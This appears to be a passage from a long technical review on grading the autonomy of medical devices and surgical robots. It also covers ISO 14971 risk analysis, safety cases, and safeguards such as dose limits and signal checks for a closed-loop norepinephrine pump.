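Experimental robots have gone further. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described the robot SRT-H in *Science Robotics*. It had learned from recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders. One part of its software chose the next step and expressed it in words, and another part turned the words into movements. In a test on eight pig gallbladders, the robot completed the 17-task stage of gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting the duct and artery, each time without human intervention.

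During that stage the robot monitored, generated options, selected among them and executed its choice, which would suggest level 4 or even 5. But the organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not open the abdomen or decide whether surgery was needed. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of around 30%.

Nagy and Haidegger offer a good way to express such limits: they rate the difficulty of the surroundings and of the task, each from 1 to 5, separately from autonomy. The environment scale runs from simple training models, through bone and soft tissue, to a living body with all its movements. The task scale runs from moving pegs on a board to stopping acute bleeding. SRT-H might score 4 for environment, because it worked on real soft tissue outside the body, and 4 for the task. At the time of their paper,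 most research groups were using simplified silicone models, and the most commonly automated exercise was moving pegs.

Routine care is still well behind these experiments. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most autonomous and semi-autonomous clinical robots work in narrow settings, rely on fixed behaviours or need close control by a clinician. They describe clinical autonomy as developing through limited, supervised subtasks.

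### Grading an insulin pump

The iLet's degree of autonomy depends heavily on which task is assessed. It adjusts background insulin automatically every five minutes, but it relies on the wearer to announce meals. The table describes these two tasks and the milling of bone by TSolution One.

| Function | iLet: background insulin | iLet: meal dose | TSolution One: bone milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Device, with occasional checks by the wearer | Shared: the wearer knows about the meal, and the device reads glucose | Shared: the surgeon watches the screen and the cutting tool |
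| Generate | Device | Shared: the wearer describes the meal, and the device calculates a dose | Planning software |
| Select | Device | Shared: the wearer decides whether to announce the meal, and the device sets the dose | Surgeon |
| Execute | Device | Device | Robot |

To give the iLet a single level, a grader can adapt LASR by replacing "surgeon" with "wearer". For background insulin, the steps are as follows:

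1. The wearer doesn't control each dose directly, so the pump is above level 1.
2. The wearer enters a body weight and can choose a glucose target, but the algorithm works out the doses. This puts the pump above level 2.
3. The pump doesn't offer the wearer a choice of doses, so it is above level 3.
4. The pump can't handle every problem alone. The wearer has to eat sugar during a low, replace a blocked infusion set and inject insulin if the pump fails. This keeps it below level 5.

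The result is level 4, but the iLet is closer to level 5 in one respect. At level 4 in LASR, a person approves the plan before the robot starts, whereas nobody approves the iLet's background doses, which it can change 288 times a day.

The meal dose gets a lower grade. The pump can't start a meal dose by itself and needs the wearer's description of the meal, which suggests level 2. But it also uses what it has learned about the wearer to calculate the dose, which supports level 3.

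LASR grades a machine by its highest capability, so the iLet as a whole would be at level 4. That level describes its small doses better than its largest ones, which are for meals and need a person to start them.

### Grading a bone-milling robot

Before a knee or hip replacement, the surgeon has to shape the bone to fit the implant. According to Lee and colleagues, TSolution One's software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy. The robot then cuts the bone automatically while the surgeon watches.

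Lee and colleagues put the robot at level 3 under LASR. It is above level 1 because the surgeon doesn't guide the cutter, and above level 2 because the software produces the plan. It is below level 4 because the surgeon decides which plan to use and can revise it.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4. They don't name TSolution One, but they describe the same arrangement, in which the surgeon validates a plan and registers the patient's anatomy, and the robot removes the bone in a programmed sequence under supervision. They assign this level because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue.

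The two papers agree on the facts and would fill in the function table in much the same way. They disagree about which fact determines the level. For LASR, much depends on who made the plan:

- If the surgeon draws up the plan and the robot follows it, the robot is at level 2.
- If the software proposes a plan that the surgeon can revise, the robot is at level 3.
- If the software selects the best plan and the surgeon only approves it, the robot may be at level 4.

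The robot could cut in the same way in all three cases. A surgeon standing beside it would have the same view, the same stop button and the same time to react. The difference between these levels therefore has little to do with how hard the robot is to supervise while it cuts.

The gap would probably be wider for AquaBeam. Lee and colleagues put it at level 2, but the reasoning in *Surgery 4.0* points to level 4 because the waterjet removes tissue automatically once the treatment map is complete.

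### Are the levels reliable?

A disagreement between two papers shows that "level 4" means little unless the writer also names the scale and the rule for applying it, but it doesn't show how often graders disagree in general. To test that, several trained graders would independently grade the same devices from the same documents, and their rate of agreement would be measured. Lee and colleagues report no such measure. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that their separate scale for the maturity of whole operating theatres still needs a test of agreement between raters, and the autonomy scale needs one just as much.

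The test should concentrate on devices that are hard to grade. Since 86% of the robots in the review are at level 1, two graders who assigned levels at random in the review's proportions would agree about 75% of the time (0.86² + 0.08² + 0.06² ≈ 0.75). Graders who agreed on all 42 level 1 robots would reach 86% agreement even if the scale failed to produce agreement on any of the seven robots with more autonomy.

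Graders also need to agree on where the task begins and ends. *Surgery 4.0* puts pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", because they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician in the loop. That rating is right if the task is to detect a dangerous rhythm and treat it. If the task is to manage the patient's heart disease, a defibrillator is well below level 5, because a doctor still decides whether to implant it and how many fast beats it should count before a shock.

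The function-by-function method has this problem too, and graders can also disagree about whether a function is "shared". But its table shows where they disagree, which a single grade such as "3" or "4" does not. If one grader assigns "select" to the surgeon and another assigns it to the software, they can settle the matter by checking how the planning software works.

### What a single level leaves out

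Lee and colleagues' review places a robot that harvests hair follicles and one that mills bone at level 3. A mistake may waste a graft in hair harvesting but leave a patient with a badly fitting knee implant in bone milling. A surgeon using a level 1 robot near a major artery could do more harm than either of these robots.

Automation can make harm more or less likely, so a higher level of autonomy does not by itself mean a higher risk. A machine may make fewer mistakes than a tired person, but an August 2025 draft of ISO's *Medical devices* notes that high autonomy can reduce a user's situation awareness and ability to intervene. In the large trial of premature infants, automatic oxygen control raised the level of autonomy without clearly changing outcomes.

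A device's level of autonomy also doesn't account for the setting. A blood pressure controller has the same level in an intensive care unit, where a nurse is close by, as on a ward where one nurse looks after many patients. Lee and colleagues found that 73% of the robots were for a variety of procedures across different specialties. Each of these robots has one level for all its procedures, although the same error may be easy to repair in one operation and fatal in another.

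The level also doesn't show whether anyone can supervise the device. By the reasoning above, a bone-milling robot and an insulin pump could both be at level 4, but the surgeon is watching the cutter and has little else to do, while the pump's wearer may be asleep. *Surgery 4.0* also gives level 4 to laser eye surgery, on the basis that the surgeon supervises it in real time. But some robotic eye surgery is too fast for human control, so the surgeon may be able to do little more than stop the rest of the treatment.

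Finally, a device can change mode during use. For cars, ISO and SAE (2021) apply the level to whichever driving feature is engaged at the time, so the same car can be at different levels on one journey. LASR instead gives a robot one permanent grade, based on the most it can do. Suppose a blood pressure controller works at level 4 for 23 hours, then loses its sensor and switches to a fixed infusion rate. For the next hour, the nurse has to monitor the patient and choose every dose change. The device's official level is still 4, which is wrong for that hour, when the nurse most needs to know who is in control.

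### Why use levels at all?

Levels still have practical uses. Lee and colleagues needed a common scale to show that only seven of 49 robots went beyond continuous surgeon control. A hospital that buys dozens of devices can't study a function table for each one, so a single number helps it decide which need a closer look.

A level can also help reveal gradual change. The FDA clears most surgical robots because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes leads to a machine very different from the original. If each clearance included the robot's level, a move from 2 to 3 would be easy to notice and could prompt a request for clinical evidence. All three level 3 robots already had such evidence, compared with 31% of level 1 robots, though three robots are too few to establish a pattern.

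Such a threshold works only if graders agree about the devices near it. If scrutiny began at level 4, bone-milling robots would receive it under the reasoning in *Surgery 4.0* but not under LASR. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to give the regulator the lower grade and advertise the higher one. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised AI or machine-learning features that did not appear in the FDA's summaries.

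A manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by stating the task, mode and scale along with the level, and attaching the function table. For the iLet, the manufacturer would write "level 4 on LASR for background insulin, with the sensor working; level 2 or 3 for meals". Unlike "level 4" alone, this makes clear that the wearer still has to announce meals.

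## How does autonomy enter the risk analysis and the safety case?

A function table shows which parts of a task a device has taken over. To estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm, manufacturers also need a risk analysis, usually following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Autonomy complicates the estimate because a person's failure to step in becomes one of the events that can lead to harm, and the manufacturer has to judge how often it will happen.

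ISO/TS 24971-2, the ISO (2026) specification for devices that use machine learning, goes through the standard clause by clause without adding requirements. iTeh Standards' *FprCEN ISO/TS 24971-2* (2026), the final draft from February, includes the clauses on risk control. Extracts in Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) show that the published edition kept the draft's scope and nearly all of its introduction. A manufacturer should still take the exact wording of the other clauses from the published edition.

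### From intended use to a risk estimate

Suppose a company is developing a pump that gives norepinephrine to keep a patient's mean arterial pressure at 65 millimetres of mercury. A machine-learning model predicts how the patient will respond to each dose change. The company starts by describing the intended use, perhaps adults with septic shock in an intensive care unit where each nurse looks after at most two patients. The description includes the staffing level because the company will later rely on the nurse to catch faults.

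The company must also document reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the final draft, this includes use error, such as a mistake by someone who can't tell what the device is doing. It is also foreseeable that a hospital will give each nurse six patients because the pumps need so little attention.

The next step is to identify hazards and the events through which they could injure someone. One hazard is that the pump can give too little of the drug, as in the earlier example of a slipped pressure sensor:

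1. The pressure sensor slips 27 centimetres below the level of the patient's heart and reads 20 millimetres too high.
2. The controller reduces the drug until the reading is back at 65.
3. The patient's true pressure is now 45.
4. The nurse does not correct the problem in time.
5. The low pressure injures the patient's kidneys.

Because the pump reduces the dose itself, the nurse only has to do nothing for the harm to follow.

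The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) lists many other ways a user can fail to act, such as ignoring frequent warnings or muffling the speaker. Some of these failures are hard to predict through analysis alone. The FDA's closed-loop guidance notes that errors related to automation may not appear until people use the device in realistic conditions. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur and when the device enters a fallback mode.

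To estimate the risk, ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then causes an injury. In the example, the dangerous situation is a true pressure of 45, and the chance of injury depends largely on the nurse.

The final draft says that the probability of some machine-learning risks may be impossible to estimate. The manufacturer should then judge the risk by the severity of the possible harm alone. This helps prevent the use of invented numbers. Leveson and Turner found that the maker of the Therac-25 had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. Judging the risk by severity would have led to a demand for protection that did not depend on the software, like the circuits on the older Therac-20.

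### Where oversight counts as a risk control

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider risk controls in a fixed order of priority. The table gives examples from iTeh Standards' copy of the final draft and possible equivalents for the norepinephrine pump.

| Type of control, in order of priority | Examples in the final draft | Norepinephrine pump |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Choice and design of the model; entry fields that accept only realistic data | A limit on how fast the pump can reduce the dose |
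| Protective measures in the device or its manufacture | Human oversight with intervention mechanisms; alarms | An alarm, a stop control and a manual mode |
| Information for safety and user training | A strategy for handing control to the user; instructions for maintaining users' skills | A screen that explains why automatic control has ended; regular practice at manual dosing |

Human oversight therefore ranks above training, even though oversight rarely works without training. A stop control is part of the device, but it depends on the manual skill of a nurse, which the company leaves to the hospital to maintain. If that skill has faded, the protective measure may not work. It would be reasonable to credit oversight only as far as the arrangements for handover and practice support it.

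For each control, the company has to verify that it exists in the finished device and that it reduces the risk. An engineer can verify that a stop control exists by pressing it and timing how long the motor takes to stop. This test doesn't show whether a nurse will hear the alarm, understand it, reach the bed and choose the right dose. The final draft suggests usability evaluation to check this, and gives the effectiveness of an intervention feature as an example. The FDA also expects manufacturers to verify that users can perform the tasks a fallback mode leaves to them.

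Simulator tests of whether nurses can take over from a device are usually too small to support strong claims. If all 15 nurses in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, and if all 30 of 30 succeed, it could still be nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of nurses would fail, the company would need 299 successes in a row.

Controls can also create new risks, which ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to assess. A stop control can cut off a drug the patient needs, and a new alarm adds to the noise that leads nurses to ignore alarms.

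### How much credit does oversight deserve?

The risk that remains after all the controls are in place is called the residual risk. For faults that a nurse is supposed to catch, a simple estimate is:

serious harms = dangerous faults × chance of a miss × chance that a missed fault causes serious harm

Suppose there are 100 dangerous faults a year across all the pumps in use, 30% of missed faults cause serious harm, and a timely correction always prevents it. If nurses miss 5% of faults, there will be 1.5 serious harms a year. If they miss 20%, there will be 6, and if they miss half, 15. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the rate of missed faults, and experiments with wrong diagnostic advice can't be used to determine that rate for a pump.

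A single average can also mislead, because nurses may catch most faults of one type and almost none of another. Suppose 80 of the 100 faults are delivery faults, such as a blocked tube, which make the displayed pressure fall. The other 20 are sensor faults, in which the display shows a normal pressure while the true pressure falls. If the nurse relies on the same sensor as the controller, the nurse will miss all 20.

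| Assumption | Delivery faults missed (of 80) | Sensor faults missed (of 20) | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses miss 5% of all faults | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Nurses miss 5% of delivery faults and share the controller's sensor | 4 | 20 | 7.2 |
| The same, but nurses miss only 1% of delivery faults | 0.8 | 20 | 6.2 |
| Nurses miss 5% of delivery faults, and a separate arm cuff exposes 90% of sensor faults | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |

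A company that assumed 5% for every fault would underestimate the harm almost fivefold. Making nurses five times better at catching delivery faults would prevent about one serious harm a year, while the cuff would prevent more than five. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several protections a common cause failure, and the FDA says a pump's hazard analysis should cover these failures.

Alarms can lead to a similar mistake. If an alarm misses 10% of faults, a nurse who comes only when it sounds will miss them too. If the nurse also fails to respond correctly to 10% of the rest, 19% of faults go uncorrected (10% + 0.9 × 10%). A company might instead multiply the two 10% failure rates and conclude that only 1% go uncorrected, which would be right if the nurse watched the patient independently of the alarm.

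### Overall risk and monitoring after sale

The company then weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits, such as more time at the target pressure. The final draft says this judgement should take account of the device's level of autonomy and include situations in which the device fails "silently", without telling the user. The sensor faults in the example are silent failures.

Risk management under ISO 14971 continues after the pump goes on sale, when the company can check its assumptions about nurses. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log every change of mode and the number of times clinicians intervened. Suppose the company assumed that nurses would correct 95% of detected sensor faults within ten minutes, but according to the logs they corrected only 14 out of 20. The share not corrected in time would be 30% instead of 5%, and the risk from these faults would be six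 times the estimate. Even this would be optimistic, because faults that nobody detected might not appear as faults in the logs.

Machine learning adds another task, since the company may retrain the model on data from new patients. According to NSF, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining and when to return to an earlier version, under the published specification. Retraining can also affect supervision, because a nurse who has learned how quickly the pump usually responds may misread a new version that responds faster. A test of the nurse's ability to take over from the old version may therefore no longer be valid.

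### What a safety case adds

The results of this work go into a risk management file, which traces each hazard to its risk estimate, its controls and the tests of those controls. A safety case explains why all of this, taken together, shows that the device is safe, which even a complete file may not do. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a British study, compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper.

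The FDA describes three elements:

- A **claim** is a statement about the device, such as "a nurse will restore a safe pressure before a false reading causes harm".
- **Evidence** is information that bears on the claim, such as the results of a simulator test with nurses.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

A broad claim usually rests on several narrower ones, each with its own argument and evidence. Engineers often diagram this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, as in *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions*.

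Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, stress that a case should also state its assumptions. This lets a manufacturer build on its suppliers' cases. A sensor supplier might claim that its pressure readings are accurate as long as the sensor is level with the heart. The pump manufacturer then has to show that something keeps the sensor at that height, or that somebody will notice when it isn't. Without the written assumption, each company might think the other had dealt with the problem.

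### When does anyone ask for a safety case?

Most device manufacturers need a risk file but not a safety case. Infusion pumps are an exception in the United States. After many recalls and injuries, the FDA issued a non-binding recommendation in 2014 that manufacturers submit a safety case when they apply to sell a new or modified pump. The FDA's closed-loop guidance also refers manufacturers to this recommendation if their device uses an infusion pump to deliver the drug, so the recommendation would apply to the norepinephrine pump.

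According to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010), the FDA found that companies' first assurance cases for infusion pumps were not particularly successful. The 2014 guidance therefore includes advice drawn from the agency's reviews of such cases, for example that every hazardous situation should have at least one control.

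England requires safety cases for health information technology. The standard DCB0129 applies to developers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that adopt their products. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes both as legally required. They cover clinical decision support as well as electronic records, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* states that suppliers must submit a safety case report and a hazard log to have a product released. A consultation on revising the two standards closed on 11 September 2026, and the Safety Critical Systems Club reports that one aim is to reflect advances in AI.

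Giving the hospital its own duties makes sense for a supervised device, because the pump company can show that a nurse two minutes away will arrive in time, but only the hospital can show that its nurses are that close.

### A short safety case for an infusion pump

The main claim for the norepinephrine pump could be that it is acceptably safe for adults with septic shock in intensive care units where each nurse has no more than two patients. Five narrower claims might support this claim.

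| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump normally keeps pressure near the target | The controller copes with the differences expected between patients | Simulations, animal studies and a clinical trial | Patients unlike those in the trial |
| If the sensor disconnects, the pump switches to a fixed dose and raises an alarm | Disconnection produces a signal the pump can recognise | Tests with sensors disconnected on purpose | A failing sensor whose signal looks normal |
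| The pump detects a false pressure reading | An arm cuff measures the pressure separately | Tests with displaced sensors | A cuff that is inaccurate when pressure is very low |
| A nurse can take over before the patient is harmed | The nurse is nearby, gets the necessary information and has practised | A simulator study, training records and staffing records | Two patients who need the nurse at once |
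| The hospital will notice if any of this stops being true | Logs and incident reports reveal missed faults | Monthly reviews | Silent failures that leave no record |

The claims about detection and takeover have to be checked together, because both steps must be finished before harm begins. Suppose the cuff inflates every five minutes, and the alarm sounds after two readings in a row disagree with the sensor. Detection could then take ten minutes. If the nurse needs two minutes to respond and the extra norepinephrine takes 2 minutes 15 seconds to work, the correction could come 14 minutes 15 seconds after the fault. If harm begins at ten minutes, the claim that the nurse can prevent it is false, because detection alone could take that long.

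The company could set the alarm to sound after a single disagreement, which would reduce the total to 9 minutes 15 seconds. That would leave a margin of only 45 seconds and cause more false alarms. It could instead limit how fast the pump reduces the dose, so that harm takes at least 20 minutes to begin. The nurse would then have almost six minutes to spare, even with the slower alarm.

The limit also makes the pump slower to reduce the drug when the pressure really is too high. Adler and Klaes describe the same problem in industrial robots, where a weaker and slower gripper is safer but less useful. The limit may well be worthwhile for the pump, since it gives every nurse more time without requiring them to be more alert.

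### The wider system around the pump

A pump can work as designed and still be part of a dangerous process. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that examined autonomous infusion in intensive care by studying the whole clinical system, not just the technology. The researchers used four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore people's views on risk, handover and accident investigation.

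They also applied three safety analysis methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how activities depend on one another and how ordinary variations in them can combine to cause problems. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach breaks a task into steps and identifies the errors a person could make at each one. The third method was NHS Digital's SMART approach.

When a norepinephrine syringe runs out, the infusion stops briefly and the patient's blood pressure falls. A closed-loop pump might respond by setting a higher rate. If the nurse connects the new syringe before the rate comes down again, the patient gets too much of the drug. Neither the pump nor the nurse has made an obvious mistake, so a risk analysis of either one alone could miss the problem.

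One of the project's six recommendations is therefore to analyse hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or system. The project also recommends that developers design for situation awareness, handover and differences in how people perform, and consider the effect on patients' relationships with clinicians. Clinicians should have training to keep their core skills and learn the limits of AI. Hospitals should consider new specialist roles in AI, and regulators should set up an integrated system for governing safety. These recommendations are based on interviews and analysis, and the project did not measure whether following them would prevent injuries.

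### Evidence for a system that learned to treat sepsis

The AI Clinician is a harder case than a pump with a fixed target, because it recommends doses of both intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine) without a target set by a doctor. Researchers at Imperial College London developed it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. The developers divided each record into four-hour blocks and grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states.

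*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) explains why safety evidence is harder to collect for sepsis treatment software than for software that recognises strokes on scans. Experts can label a scan, but they disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so there is no agreed answer to compare the software's output with. The software also can't test treatments on real patients, and no simulator is realistic enough to replace them. Finally, a dose of fluid may improve blood pressure at once but damage the kidneys days later, so it is hard to know which decision caused which outcome.

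Festor and colleagues argue that the safety case should also vary with the system's autonomy, which they grade from 0 to 4 by how the software and the clinician share decisions:

- At level 1 the software only suggests doses, so the case needs evidence that doctors will reject bad ones.
- At level 2 it changes doses while a clinician checks continuously, so the case has to show that the clinician can notice an error and take over.
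- At level 3 it works without continuous checking and calls for help, so it must recognise when it is uncertain, early enough for someone to respond.
- At level 4 nobody is available to help, so it has to handle every situation within its scope.

They put existing systems for controlling blood pressure during surgery at level 2, because an anaesthetist is there throughout. The same controller, with the same software, would be at level 3 and need a different safety case if a nurse came only when the alarm sounded.

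### The AMLAS method

The University of York developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Its six stages are setting the scope, defining safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Its main purpose is to connect hazards in the whole system to requirements for the model. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*.

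*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. It used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions as unsafe, then counted how often doctors had made them.

| Patient's condition | Decision defined as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
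| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure (a rough sign of too little fluid) | No fluid | 54% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe option less often than doctors in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the third one listed. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made unsafe decisions 2.2% of the time and the retrained system 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

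This usefully shows how to turn a clinical hazard into a requirement that engineers can test, but it is weak evidence of safety. The counts come from the data used to train the system, whereas the ISO specification calls for separate test data. The system was also graded on the same four rules it had been penalised for breaking. The definitions of "unsafe" are debatable too. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

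The retrained system still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations. A simple check outside the model could have blocked every one, because a computer can compare the measurements and doses in each rule with fixed limits. Such a check would give stronger protection than a penalty during training, but it would also block the recommendations that were right for unusual patients.

All of this evidence comes from old records, so nobody was treated on the system's advice. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* reports a further study in a simulated intensive care unit, which tested what led 40 doctors to trust or question the system's suggestions. This study is directly relevant to the claim needed at level 1, that doctors will reject bad doses. There is still little evidence for higher levels. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management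 in Sepsis* finds that most research on AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective and concludes that unsupervised use will need stronger evidence.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A safety case argues that a device is safe, and people who set out to prove something tend to notice the evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, has made this objection to safety cases in general and argues that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

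In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A pump company could make the same mistake if it tested whether nurses can take over from the pump using only experienced nurses who know that a fault is coming.

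Defenders of safety cases can point out that the FDA recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the search for hazards was complete. The FDA also compares the arguments in a safety case with data from pumps already on the market, and suggests that manufacturers do the same. It is hard for a manufacturer to keep claiming that a fault is negligible when similar pumps have been recalled for it.

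Manufacturers can also set acceptance criteria, which define what counts as success, before they see any test results. The introduction to the ISO specification, as Certifico reproduces it, advises them to do this at the start of development, because the results could otherwise influence the choice of criteria.

Adler and Klaes defend safety cases more generally. When a manufacturer simply complies with a standard, the argument that compliance makes the device safe remains implicit, so an auditor can't easily examine it. A safety case exposes the argument and its assumptions to criticism. A risk file can be just as biased as a safety case, but the bias may be harder to find.

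These replies work only if someone with enough time and knowledge tries to defeat the argument. In the pump example, an independent reviewer could start from the last column of the table and look for a cuff that fails at low pressure or a shift on which one nurse had four patients. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against a case that the manufacturer writes alone, after finishing the design. There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make medical devices safer than good risk files do.

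### Gaps in the standards

NSF calls the exclusion of generative AI from ISO/TS 24971-2 "conceptually leaky", because generative models fit the specification's definition of machine learning. It is unclear, for example, whether the exclusion applies to a device that uses a language model only to sort patients into fixed categories. Manufacturers have to decide this themselves and justify the decision in the risk file. ISO 14971 still applies to an excluded device, but without the specification's additional guidance.

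The FDA's closed-loop guidance, by contrast, covers feedback control in detail but is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The FDA does ask manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users, and it advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency. The company with the norepinephrine pump could therefore use the ISO specification for its model and the FDA guidance for its control loop. A company whose pump used a language model to choose doses would get little specific help from either document.

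Neither document specifies how reliable a learned model has to be. NSF notes that the ISO specification mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but doesn't work them out. Adler and Klaes explain why a fixed number is hard to set. The strictest level in industrial safety standards allows a safety function to fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical classification models between one in ten and one in 1,000. Newer models may do much better, but showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 times would take about 300,000 tests without a single failure.

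Existing methods also tend to treat safety as a property of the device in its intended setting, although the patient's condition and the available help can change within hours. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a "trajectory safety case" for AI systems that manage a patient over a long period. This safety case would specify who reviews the system's actions, how quickly they must respond and when the system should lose some of its authority. For the norepinephrine pump, the safety argument might hold at noon, when the patient needs a low dose and a second nurse is free, but fail at three in the morning, when the dose is near its maximum and the only nurse nearby is resuscitating someone else.

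## What must a device do for itself when nobody can watch it closely?

At night, an automatic norepinephrine pump may have to keep its patient safe for several minutes before a nurse is free to come. During that time it has to do part of the nurse's work by checking that the blood pressure reading is believable, keeping the dose within safe limits, and switching to a mode the patient can tolerate if something fails. It also has to call for help and give the nurse enough information to take over.

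Much of the advice on building these functions is in the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices and in IEC 60601-1-10, a 2007 standard for closed-loop controllers that was amended in 2013 and 2020. The guidance makes recommendations, while the standard sets requirements that a manufacturer must meet to claim compliance. The standard's introduction warns that classical software validation may not be enough to show that risk is acceptable in all clinical conditions. For example, a pump's software can work as designed and still overdose a patient who is unusually sensitive to the drug.

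### Starting and ending automatic control

The FDA recommends entrance criteria, which specify the information a device needs before it can begin automatic control. For the norepinephrine pump, these might be the drug's concentration, the target pressure, a minute of good signal from the arterial line and a recent arm-cuff reading that agrees with it. If anything is missing, the pump stays in manual mode. This protection takes little extra work because it catches errors while a nurse is certain to be at the bedside.

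Exit criteria cover the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends. For example, a nurse who switches the pump to manual mode to take the patient for a scan needs to know how the pressure responded to the last few changes in rate.

Returning to automatic control needs the same care. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for details of any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise the pump's running total would leave out any manual doses, and a limit on the total dose would no longer protect the patient.

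### Limits on the dose

The FDA suggests several kinds of limit:

- the highest and lowest rate of delivery
- the total delivered over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to
- how fast the rate can change
- how far the controlled variable can go past its target

Some limits are absolute. For example, a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never give less than 21% oxygen. Limits like this work whatever causes a bad dose, so they also protect against faults that nobody foresaw.

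Suppose the norepinephrine pump can't exceed 20 micrograms a minute, and can raise its rate by at most 1 microgram a minute each minute. If a fault makes the controller command the maximum when the patient is on 10, the rate will be only 12 two minutes later. But if the patient's blood pressure really has collapsed, the pump will still take ten minutes to reach 20.

Sriram and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in their experiments on pigs. They capped the infusion rate to avoid dangerously high pressure, and whenever the controller reached the cap, they raised it for the next trial.

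A simpler safeguard is an interlock, which can only reduce or stop treatment. The IEC gives the example of equipment that stops a sedative or opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen or breathing rate falls too low. The IEC does not count this equipment as a closed-loop controller, because it never restarts the drug or raises the dose. An interlock is much easier to analyse than a full controller, but it suits only treatments that are safe to stop.

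### Checking the signal

A controller can only work as well as its measurements allow. In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) review automatic blood pressure systems and identify artefact, drift and delay as the main threats to the signal. They also want manufacturers to have an explicit policy for missing data.

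| Problem | Example | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Flushing the arterial line makes the reading jump to 250 | Limits on the value and on how fast it can change |
| Drift | The reading creeps up by 1 millimetre of mercury an hour | Comparison with a separate sensor |
| Delay | A reading arrives 40 seconds late | A time stamp on every reading |
| Missing data | The sensor cable comes loose | A limit on how long the last reading can stand in |

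Drift is the hardest of these to detect from the signal itself, because each reading looks much like the one before. After 20 hours, the sensor in the example would be wrong by 20 millimetres without ever making a suspicious jump. The FDA's 2021 draft listed neither drift nor sensor failure among its examples of sensor risks. According to Al-Faruque (2023) in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, the agency added both after comments from the manufacturers GE and Medtronic.

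Missing data can be just as misleading. If the pressure signal drops out for ten seconds after a reading of 66, the controller can safely keep using that reading. If it were still using it after ten minutes, the pump would calculate doses from 66 and the screen would show a patient on target, whatever the true pressure was. Felippe and colleagues call this false confidence in the loop's stability.

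The likely problems depend on the type of sensor. An arm cuff gives a new reading only about once a minute, so the cycle from a change in blood pressure to a treatment effect takes two to four minutes. Some systems that use a catheter in an artery complete the cycle in 10 to 30 seconds. A finger cuff measures blood pressure at every heartbeat without a catheter, but its signal weakens when blood vessels narrow, so norepinephrine, which narrows them, can degrade the measurement used to control its dose.

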